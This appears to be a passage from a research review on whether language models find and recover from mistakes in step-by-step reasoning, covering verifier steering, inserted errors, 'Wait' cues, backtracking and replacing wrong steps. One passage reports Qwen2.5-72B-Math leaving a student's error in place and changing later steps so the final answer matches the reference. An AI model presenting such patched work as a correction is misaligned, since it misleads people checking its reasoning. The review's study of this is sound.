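In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how readily a model rejects steps by altering its internal state. Their models check a solution one step at a time and write a paragraph on each step. They suspected that a model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it began the paragraph, and that this inclination could be detected in its internal state at the preceding blank line.

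To find the signal, the researchers had the model check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept those it had accepted at least once and correctly rejected at least once. They averaged the model's internal states just before the paragraphs where it rejected the faulty step, then subtracted the average for the paragraphs where it accepted the step, which gave a direction towards strictness. They built a direction towards leniency in the same way from sound solutions. Adding a multiple of either direction at every paragraph break, while keeping the overall size of the internal state fixed, shifts the model's verdicts.

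On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B accepted 33.3% fewer flawed solutions under the best strict setting and rejected 56.5% fewer sound ones under the best lenient setting. Reducing one kind of error tended to increase the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate whether a solution was sound, and used the estimate to choose whether to push the model toward strictness or leniency. They intervened only at paragraph breaks where the model's internal state did not already point in the chosen direction. Across all of ProcessBench, this raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3.

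A stricter prompt could have a much worse trade-off. On GSM8K problems, telling the small Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical raised the share of first errors it located from 17.9% to 22.2%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 23.3%. A test with only flawed solutions would have shown the gain but not the much larger rise in false alarms. But on MATH problems, the same prompt improved Qwen3-8B's verdicts on both flawed and sound solutions.

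However, greater strictness can sometimes lead a model to detect a real error. In one solution, the model had accepted the claim that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. With the strict direction added, it worked through the expression and found the right result, x + 59. A missing answer might similarly lead a model to check the steps properly. The missing answer would then be an indirect cause of the rejection, but the model would also have found the error. Zhou and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they did not compare stopped and completed solutions.

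### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, an experiment needs both sound and flawed solutions that stop early. Natalia's problem gives one example of each.

| | Stopped | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 48 / 2 = 12 | 48 / 2 = 12, 48 + 12 = 60, answer 60 |
| Sound | 48 / 2 = 24 | 48 / 2 = 24, 48 + 24 = 72, answer 72 |

The flawed and sound versions of a solution should stop at the same step, so that they match in length. Li and colleagues' dataset makes this possible for most error types, since it stores the correct original beside each flawed solution and the number of the wrong step. Stopped solutions would still be shorter than completed ones to the same problems. Researchers could control for that by comparing six-step solutions cut off after three steps with solutions that are complete after three steps.

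Each model should judge all four kinds of solution under both the original prompt and one stating that solutions may be unfinished and should be rejected only for a specific error in the steps shown. The model should also correct any step it marks as wrong, since naming the last step of a stopped solution wouldn't show that it had found the error.

If stopping at the error helps models detect it, d′ will be higher for stopped solutions than for completed ones, and will remain higher when the prompt includes the warning. If models merely mark stopped solutions wrong because the answer is missing, those solutions will produce more hits and more false alarms under the original prompt, and the warning will reduce both. A higher d′ for completed solutions would support completing them.

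For models like Gemini Pro, the experiment could be small. With 100 correct but unfinished solutions, a false-alarm rate of one third would have a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to distinguish it from a rate of 3%. Confirming a three-point change in a hit rate near 90%, like the changes seen for GPT-4, would take about 1,600 solutions of each kind.

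## Do models that carry on past an error notice it and recover?

If a model catches its mistakes as it writes, a completed solution will usually contain the correction, and stopping at the first error would lose it. Otherwise, most of what follows the error will be wrong because of it. Experiments have found both recovery and failure to recover. Strong reasoning models nearly always recover from one wrong step inserted into their own correct working. Ordinary models usually build on an inserted error, and reasoning models often fail too when the inserted text is an entire wrong solution. Recovery from errors that models make themselves is harder to measure and seems much less common.

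### Three ways to continue

Suppose a model must continue from "48 / 2 = 12" in Natalia's problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a wrong step like this. The model can propagate the error ("48 + 12 = 60"), correct it openly ("Actually, half of 48 is 24"), or bypass it by writing "48 + 24 = 72" without comment. In one example of propagation, the inserted step was that A is left of B and B is left of C, so A must be right of C. Gemma 2 9B continued with the order C, A, B, which accepts the false conclusion and contradicts the second premise.

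A correction and a bypass lead to the same final answer, but a bypass leaves the false line in the text with no sign that the reader should ignore it. Most experiments on recovery score only the final answer, so their figures combine the two. The completed solutions in the 2024 experiment contained no corrections or bypasses.

### One mistake in a partial solution

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models correct a mistake without being prompted to look for one. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail in this opening, such as a number, an operator or a key phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The researchers repeated the test with openings from a separate model, so that all the models also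 continued from the same text.

In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour, with overtime at 1.2 times that rate. The altered solution put the overtime rate at 1.5 times, or $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2, not 1.5, and changed the overtime rate to $12.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own opening |
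|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Even models without reasoning training corrected some errors, as Silver and colleagues emphasise, but the three smallest models reached the right answer on only about one GSM8K problem in ten, and only R1 came close to its usual score. QwQ, the other reasoning model, recovered far more often when it had written the opening itself than when another model had. The researchers suggest that QwQ's habit of checking itself depended on a familiar writing style.

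Most models kept a larger share of their normal score on the harder MATH-500 problems. A 100-token opening is probably a smaller part of the solution to a hard problem, which would leave the model more of the solution in which to find the mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

Newer reasoning models did even better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models and cut it off at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Qwen2.5-32B added a plausible but wrong step to the end of the shortened text, and the original model continued from there eight times. For the solving model, this is equivalent to a stopped solution, because the text it receives ends at the error.

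The next table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer. The last two columns are for logic problems, and in those the model wrote one paragraph between each wrong step and the next.

| Model | Mathematics, wrong step at 10% | Mathematics, wrong step at 90% | Logic, one wrong step | Logic, five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 93.3 | 63.4 | 45.6 |
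| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.7 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 93.8 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

These rates come from problems that every model had already solved, so they measure whether a wrong step stops a model from solving a problem it can otherwise solve. Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been harmless. One problem asks for a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times N. The paper's example of a wrong step sets 500 + N equal to 9N − 12, which is correct and leads to the answer, 64.

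If many inserted steps were like this, the recovery rates are too high. But models recovered about as often when von Recum and colleagues inserted a false mathematical claim instead. For the same problem, the claim was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. Nine times 64 is 576, and putting a 5 in front of 64 gives 564, so the claim is false. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected it at once and returned to the correct equation.

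### A whole wrong solution in the model's thinking

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much poorer recovery with some of the same models. They placed one of four kinds of unhelpful text at the start of a model's thinking and let it continue:

- uninformative text, which rambles without using any detail of the problem
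- irrelevant text, which solves an unrelated problem
- misdirecting text, which solves a slightly altered version of the problem
- incorrect text, which attempts the right problem but reaches a wrong answer.

The main tests gave five R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, questions on mathematics, science and programming. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the incorrect text, which continued through to its wrong conclusion. One example included a claim that the calculation could be trusted, although it gave 1/9 instead of 3/56.

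The researchers first asked the models to identify unhelpful text without continuing from it. Most models identified uninformative and irrelevant text very accurately, and larger models did better. All of them struggled to identify incorrect solutions but were much better at accepting correct ones. However, the researchers had told them not to solve the problem themselves, which ruled out an obvious way to check the solutions.

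When the same text appeared in the model's own thinking, accuracy fell for every kind of text, by as much as 92% of its original level. The gap between identifying the text and recovering from it was largest for irrelevant text, which large models almost always recognised as irrelevant but often continued anyway. The gap was smaller for incorrect solutions because the models were poor at both identifying them and recovering from them.

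Smaller models sometimes recovered better than larger ones. When the inserted text was the first 10% of an irrelevant solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar trend. Yang and colleagues examined 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, it carried on with the irrelevant subject. In 29 of the 30, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but checked only details of the wrong problem. The smaller models' advantage appeared with irrelevant and misdirecting text, but not with incorrect solutions.

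In these two studies, models recovered almost every time when the text ended at a wrong step, and often failed when it continued to a wrong answer. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the stopping point explains the different results. Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's own sound reasoning before the error and used only problems it had solved. Yang and colleagues used another model's text, which could contain several errors, and tested incorrect solutions only on questions that the small model had failed at least once in five attempts. Yang and colleagues' results are closer to those for complete wrong drafts in a prompt, which also lowered reasoning models' scores.

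### Whose mistake it appears to be

Tsui measured how the position of an error affects recovery, using three sets of problems. The easiest has one-line tasks, such as adding 1 to a number. The second has GSM8K solutions with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted. The third has mathematics solutions with errors that a version of GPT-4 made while solving the problems. For the last two sets, the main test cut off the flawed solutions before the final answer. The table gives average accuracy for 14 models, including four Qwen3 models run with their reasoning mode off.

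| Where the error stood | One-line tasks | GSM8K, inserted errors | Harder mathematics, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Correction rates varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick corrected 95% of the errors in the one-line tasks when they appeared in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected less than 1%. Several models often wrote nothing after the error, which counted as a failure.

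Later work makes it less likely that the gap came from the new turn that a user's message brings. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier thoughts. They then told the model to check its reasoning, so every condition included a new turn. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

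Qwen2.5-72B openly rejected the claim in 17% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, and in 70% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate rose from 0% to 87%. At least one of the new labels produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone explained little, since repeating the claim among Qwen's thoughts raised its rejection rate by only 7 points.

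These percentages count only corrections the model stated openly. Qwen often reached the right answer without stating a correction, and relabelling the claim made little difference to final answers. The label therefore mainly affected whether the model retracted the false line. The samples were small, with 30 problems for most combinations, and the researchers chose problems where the model had previously left the error uncorrected.

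Reasoning models gained much less because they already corrected more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the claims in its own thoughts, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them in a small separate check. Tsui likewise found little or no gap between the two positions in reasoning models.

### "Wait" and the room left to think

In Tsui's experiment, adding "Wait" to the end of the flawed text shrank the blind spot by an average of 89.3%, without any further training. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

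The same cue had very different effects in two other studies. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points for incorrect solutions and full-length misdirecting ones, but still reached at most about half its normal level on either. A general instruction to look out for mistakes had almost no effect. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, "Wait" after a wrong step added less than one point on average, because most of the models already recovered nearly every time.

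Models that recover often write such cues themselves. von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to find sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning. After an intervention, the share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Expressing doubt did not guarantee recovery, and it was only slightly more common in attempts that succeeded.

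When the researchers instead had another model reword the correct reasoning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% and accuracy dropped. Llama-Nemotron-8B answered correctly 80% of the time when the first tenth of its reasoning was reworded, compared with 99% when there was a wrong step at the same point. The loss of doubt may partly explain the drop in accuracy, but the rewording also changed the style in other ways.

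Recovery also takes extra tokens. A wrong step lengthened most models' reasoning by 9% to 32%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote almost five times as much as before, but it also did this after a harmless added step, so the error was not the cause. Tsui allowed 1,024 tokens per response and reached the same conclusion with 4,096 on the hardest set, which suggests that the token limit did not cause the blind spot on that set.

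Whether the model has already given an answer may matter more than how many tokens it has left. Tsui found a much larger blind spot when the flawed text included a final answer. This is consistent with the case for stopping at the error, because a model that hasn't yet given an answer still has to continue the solution. The presence of an answer may also help explain why models recovered poorly from incorrect solutions in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the inserted text had already reached a conclusion.

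### Training on mistakes and retries

Ordinary training examples rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. In five collections of them, Tsui found that about 90% or more of the responses contained no correction marker such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 markers in one and 170 in the other. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% across the three problem sets, compared with 88% when "Wait" was added and 84% with its reasoning mode on. Switching on the reasoning mode, like adding "Wait", may therefore have made this model more likely to use an ability it already had.

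*Physics of Language Models* tested the effect of training more directly in 2024, with small models trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Some quantities in these problems depend on others. For example, the number of school daypacks in a film studio equals 12 plus two other quantities. The typical mistake is to start defining the number of daypacks before finding those two.

The researchers trained models only on correct solutions. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to be calculated. Across all possible quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time. When the model had chosen the wrong quantity, the probe detected this in about 60% of cases. The researchers call this signal "regret", but it means only that the model's internal state after the choice contains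 evidence against that choice. Naming the quantity leads the model to process what the calculation requires, which may reveal that something is missing.

In a procedure called "retry upon regret", software deleted a sentence when the probe detected a mistake in it, and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. On problems that needed 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The retries relied on chance to produce a better sentence, and the probe missed many of the mistakes that mattered.

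Changing the training data worked much better. The researchers inserted a wrong start before each correct sentence with a fixed probability, followed by a marker that withdrew it. When that probability was one half, accuracy on the same problems rose to about 95%. The models trained on this "retry data" saw the same amount of text as the others, so they saw fewer problems.

These models made few mistakes, even though they were trained on many. If 20% of the starts at some point in the training data are wrong, a correct start is still the most likely continuation. Models trained with that error rate withdrew fewer than 0.3 starts per problem on average.

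The timing of the training also mattered. Models that had first learned from correct solutions gained little from retry data when the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. Retraining all the weights worked, but it took as much data as the original training. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that one added word is enough. A likely explanation is that large models have seen some corrections in their varied training text, while the small models had seen none.

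In the retry data, the marker cancelled each mistake before the solution gave a value for the quantity involved. No later step used the mistake, so the models learned to abandon a bad start but not to trace a wrong result back through several steps.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A reasoning model can also leave an error in its thinking uncorrected and still give the right answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' thinking with a passage containing an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, R1-Distill-32B carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer, $18, after its thinking ended.

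On GSM8K problems, three R1-Distill models reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the thinking itself in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its thinking more often, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of cases from the harder MATH-500. It corrected only the final answer in a further 20% and 11%, respectively.

To test whether the models had ignored their thinking and solved the problem again, the researchers hid the question during the answer stage and, in a separate test, made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both tests. The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it.

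Internal evidence of an error does not guarantee a repair, though. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect reasoning. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors, and they describe it as "diagnostic, not causal".

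Phan and colleagues had more success with a different signal, found by comparing runs where the model recovered from an inserted error with normal runs. Strengthening this signal raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. The gains were mostly small on problems without inserted errors.

### Errors that models make by themselves

Errors that researchers insert into a solution are convenient because their location is known, but they may be unusually easy to repair. Many conflict with the problem statement or get a simple multiplication wrong, and they appear in solutions that the model could have completed correctly. An error that a model makes by itself often comes from a gap in its understanding.

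Phan and colleagues found a large difference between the two. When a model's thinking on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion without any inserted error, its final answer was right in at most 11% of cases. This figure excludes errors that the model caught earlier, because its thinking then ended with a correct conclusion. Models therefore rarely changed a wrong conclusion when giving their final answer, though they may have corrected mistakes in earlier steps.

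Models repair some of these errors. For example, the agents studied by Qi and colleagues repaired most of their non-critical mistakes. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied the mistakes of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems. These mistakes often appeared early and spread through steps that each looked reasonable given the one before, but the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same point.

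The errors that stronger models still make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that the stronger model makes fewer shallow slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors are deep ones. This could be why a model that recovers from nearly every inserted slip still fails to correct its own mistakes.

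*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) is the most direct comparison of reasoning models and ordinary ones on such errors. It measured how often a solution with at least one detected failure still reached the right answer.

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | 45.9% | 47.5% |
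| MMMU | 32.9% | 33.8% |

Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as non-reasoning models on the first three benchmarks, where step-by-step calculation helps, but had no advantage on the other two. On all five benchmarks, even reasoning models gave a wrong final answer more often than not after a failure. When a solution contained no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

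## Does fixing a mistake depend on finding and removing the wrong step?

Cutting a solution off at its first error removes the later steps, but it also puts the wrong step last, so a model that is told or has learned where the cut falls can locate the error. Some systems then delete the wrong step too. Any benefit could therefore come from revealing the error's location, removing the later steps or deleting the wrong step. Experiments suggest that cutting at the right place helps with simple mistakes. On problems that a model almost never solves, deleting the wrong step made no clear difference, while replacing it with a better one more than doubled the number of problems solved.

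### What the cut tells the model

Tony's problem from the 2024 experiment illustrates the options. Tony takes 2 hours to walk 4 miles, and the flawed solution converts the 2 hours to minutes using 50 minutes per hour.

| Version | What the model receives | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped solution | 4 / 2 = 2, 2 × 50 = 100 | |
| Marked solution | The same, with a note that step 2 is wrong | States the location |
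| Correct prefix | 4 / 2 = 2 | Removes the wrong step and the note |
| Repaired prefix | 4 / 2 = 2, 2 × 60 = 120 | Adds a correct step |

Li and colleagues gave models solutions that stopped at the first error but did not tell them so, which means the error's position could help only a model that guessed the solution ended there. Naming the type of error in the prompt raised average correction accuracy by 47.9%. This both revealed that an error existed and narrowed the search for it, so the gain could have come from better detection, better location or both.

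### Backtracking to a known mistake

The best-known evidence that locating a mistake matters for fixing it comes from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023). They collected 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. People marked the first mistake in each solution, except in the bracket task, where software marked it.

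The models of the time were poor at finding these mistakes. The best result was GPT-4's 52.9%, counting both correct step numbers and correct reports of no mistake. It scored this when judging each step with the later ones hidden, but only 39.8% when reading the whole solution at once. The difference is not clear support for stopping, because the models also flagged more sound solutions when they judged step by step. Most solutions in the collection were flawed, so the overall score favoured models that flagged more readily.

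To test correction separately, the researchers used the human labels in a backtracking procedure:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. Software deletes the first mistake and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes eight new versions of the deleted step, this time with random sampling, and software picks one that differs from the original.
4. PaLM 2 continues from the new step, again choosing the most probable tokens.

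PaLM 2 is never told that it made a mistake. The software uses the mistake's location only to determine where to cut the solution, so the experiment tests deletion combined with a ban on repeating the same step. The ban was necessary because PaLM 2 often wrote the same step again.

The table compares cutting at the true location of the mistake with cutting at a random one. It gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

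| Task | Corrected, true location | Corrected, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Using the mistake's true location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Cutting the solution at a random step achieved about half that gain on four of the tasks. Some random cuts would have hit the mistake by chance, and a cut anywhere before the mistake also removes it. Random cuts helped least on the bracket task, where solutions averaged more than 24 steps and a random cut was therefore least likely to hit the mistake.

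Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that a solution can contain a logical mistake and still end correctly. Backtracking can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its net effect depends on how accurate the model already is. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on an object-tracking task, backtracking would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

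In simulations, gains exceeded losses on most tasks once the mistake locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth usually located mistakes better than PaLM 2 did, but its best score was 37.7%.

Newer models are much better at naming the faulty step in agent logs, but they still miss most first errors in difficult physics solutions.

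### Knowing the answer without finding the mistake

If locating an error mainly required solving the problem, a model given a correct solution should do well. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* tested this on 1,002 wrong student attempts at GSM8K problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems. In one condition, the model received a reference solution. In another, it first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, making only the changes needed for correctness, and then used this version to look for the error. The table gives the percentage of first errors each model located.

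| Model | GSM8K, no reference | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, rewritten reference | Harder, no reference | Harder, reference | Harder, rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
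| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random guess | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

The reference solution helped most models, and the rewritten version usually helped more, but even the best still missed about a third of the errors in grade-school problems. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the student's error. How closely the reference matched the student's steps up to the error was a better predictor, which is consistent with the gain from rewriting.

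A model can reach the right answer without repairing the mistake. When Qwen2.5-72B-Math rewrote a student's solution, it often left the first error in place and changed later steps, apparently to make the final answer match the reference. In one case it gave several contradictory values of x, although it could do the faulty step correctly when solving the problem by itself. Human checkers judged about 70% of its rewritten solutions correct, compared with more than 93% for most other models. The 2024 experiment scored correction only by the final answer, so a rewrite like this would have counted as a success.

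When a student had misread the question, the models also often marked a step well after the misreading as the error. They did not show this pattern with calculation errors. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) addresses this gap between where an error starts and where it becomes visible. Its method looks for suspicious regions in the whole solution, examines the unclear ones in finer detail, and then compares the candidates. A solution that stops at the first error avoids part of this problem because it has no later steps to mark by mistake.

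### Deleting the wrong step or replacing it

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of keeping, deleting and replacing a wrong step. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts.

The model first received one of its own wrong solutions and a reference solution. It checked its steps against the reference, listed those that looked wrong, and wrote a single new step to replace the first of them. The researchers call this replacement an intervention. In Tony's problem, it would be "2 × 60 = 120" in place of "2 × 50 = 100". The researchers discarded any intervention that revealed the final answer. The model then continued from various starting points without seeing the reference.

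| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 40 of 334 | 0.098% |
| Correct prefix | 31 of 334 | 0.073% |
| Correct prefix and original wrong step | 29 of 334 | 0.071% |
| Correct prefix and replacement | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |
| The same, replacement by Qwen3-4B | 73 of 334 | 2.65% |
| The same, replacement by Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 101 of 334 | 2.87% |
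| The same, replacement written without the reference | 47 of 334 | 0.17% |

Deleting the wrong step made little difference, since the model solved 31 problems without it and 29 with it. Keeping the correct steps before it did not help either. The model solved nine more problems when it started from scratch, though that gap could be chance. Only replacing the wrong step with a new one produced a large gain.

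Much of that gain came from the reference solution. Without it, the model's own replacements led to 47 solved problems, compared with 31 from the prefix alone and 40 from a fresh start, so they were not much better than starting over. The larger model's replacements led to the most solved problems. Qwen3-4B, a version trained for reasoning, often didn't follow the required format and so produced fewer usable replacements, but attempts that started from them succeeded more often than attempts that started from the original model's.

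Some success rates in the table don't match the reported number of attempts. Yang, Bai and colleagues report 32 attempts per problem, but solving 31 of 334 problems at least once would then give a success rate of at least 0.29%, four times the reported figure. The rates in the first three rows would fit about 128 attempts per problem. The numbers of problems solved are a safer comparison than the reported 22-fold increase in the success rate, if every row used the same number of attempts.

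Another comparison used hints, which were opening passages from the reference solution. Of 176 problems that the model had failed even with hints, it solved 11 when given a hint and the correct prefix, 18 when given the prefix and a replacement, and 25 when given all three. Choosing problems on which hints had already failed puts hints at a disadvantage. Still, the model did best with all three, so the hint and the replacement did not simply duplicate each other.

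These problems were so hard for the model that it probably couldn't find the right next step even after a mistake was removed, and it may then have repeated the mistake or made another. Reasoning models that recovered from errors inserted into problems they could already solve didn't need to be told where the error was or have it removed. In *InT*, the model itself also judged where the error was, so some prefixes treated as correct may have contained an earlier error, which would make deletion look less useful than it is.

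The comparison does not test the effect of a long wrong continuation, because none of the starting points was a completed solution.

### Deleting the step but keeping a note

Completely deleting the wrong step also removes any sign that the earlier attempt failed, so the model can easily write the same step again, as PaLM 2 often did. Some systems keep a short description of the mistake instead.

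In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model checks its own solution, identifies the first wrong step and continues from the steps before it. One version adds the model's criticism of the previous attempt to the prompt, including where that attempt first went wrong. This tells the model about the error without presenting the wrong step as part of the solution.

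*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a similar idea for problems with explicit moves. When the model outputs a request to go back, software cuts the text to an earlier point. The software then either leaves no sign of the failed branch or inserts a record of it. The record gives the first move tried, the faulty move and the reason for rejecting that move, such as breaking a rule that each move must fill exactly one empty cell. A model that has never seen such records may not continue properly after one, so the training data include artificial examples. Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker also adds a note but leaves the wrong step in place.

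### How far back to cut

The best place to cut may be before the first error. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with strings of brackets. In a valid string, each closing bracket matches the type of the most recent open one, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on valid strings of 32 brackets, then asked it to complete unusual openings with many more square brackets than it had seen in training.

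They took openings and partial completions after which the model had written a wrong bracket, and let it try again. The next table shows how often the model completed the string correctly after they erased some of the brackets before the mistake.

| Correct brackets erased before the mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.79 |

The first row already leaves out the wrong bracket, so the rise from 0.33 to 0.79 came from erasing valid text as well. Deleting only the error worked worst. Botta and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar prefix leads the model into mistakes, and that going further back lets it replace that prefix with a more familiar one.

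This repair is much easier than what most mathematics requires. The openings were 25 to 31 brackets long, so erasing eight brackets must also have removed part of the unusual opening the model was supposed to complete, whereas a solver cannot improve a mathematical solution by deleting part of the problem. The distance is also measured in tokens, and eight tokens might be less than one step of a written solution.

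The method also seemed to help on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama, a programming model, wrote tests for a Python function. A small classifier read CodeLlama's internal state and triggered a four-token retreat when it detected an error, up to four times per response. The share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% with ordinary generation to 71.4%. A classifier that gave random verdicts produced 66.3%, which suggests that the retreats helped only when they came at the right places. But the standard error for ordinary generation was 4.2 points, so the gain is uncertain.

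*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first wrong commitment in failed solutions to mathematics problems. Such a commitment is a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification that limits what follows, rather than a small arithmetic slip. In 89% of 484 failures, the model later tried to check or change its approach but did not correct the commitment.

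Models then continued from different cuts, with the same amount of computation for each cut. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer in 17.5% of continuations when the cut came just before the wrong commitment, 6.7% when it came later, after the model had begun to check its work, and 4.3% when it was random. Two smaller models showed the same order.

The early cut removed both the wrong commitment and the text that followed it, so the gap of almost 11 points could come from either. In *InT*, removing only the wrong step made almost no difference. If that also held for these models, most of the gap would come from the later text, which would support stopping at the first error. But the two experiments used different problems and models, and nobody has run both comparisons on the same solutions.

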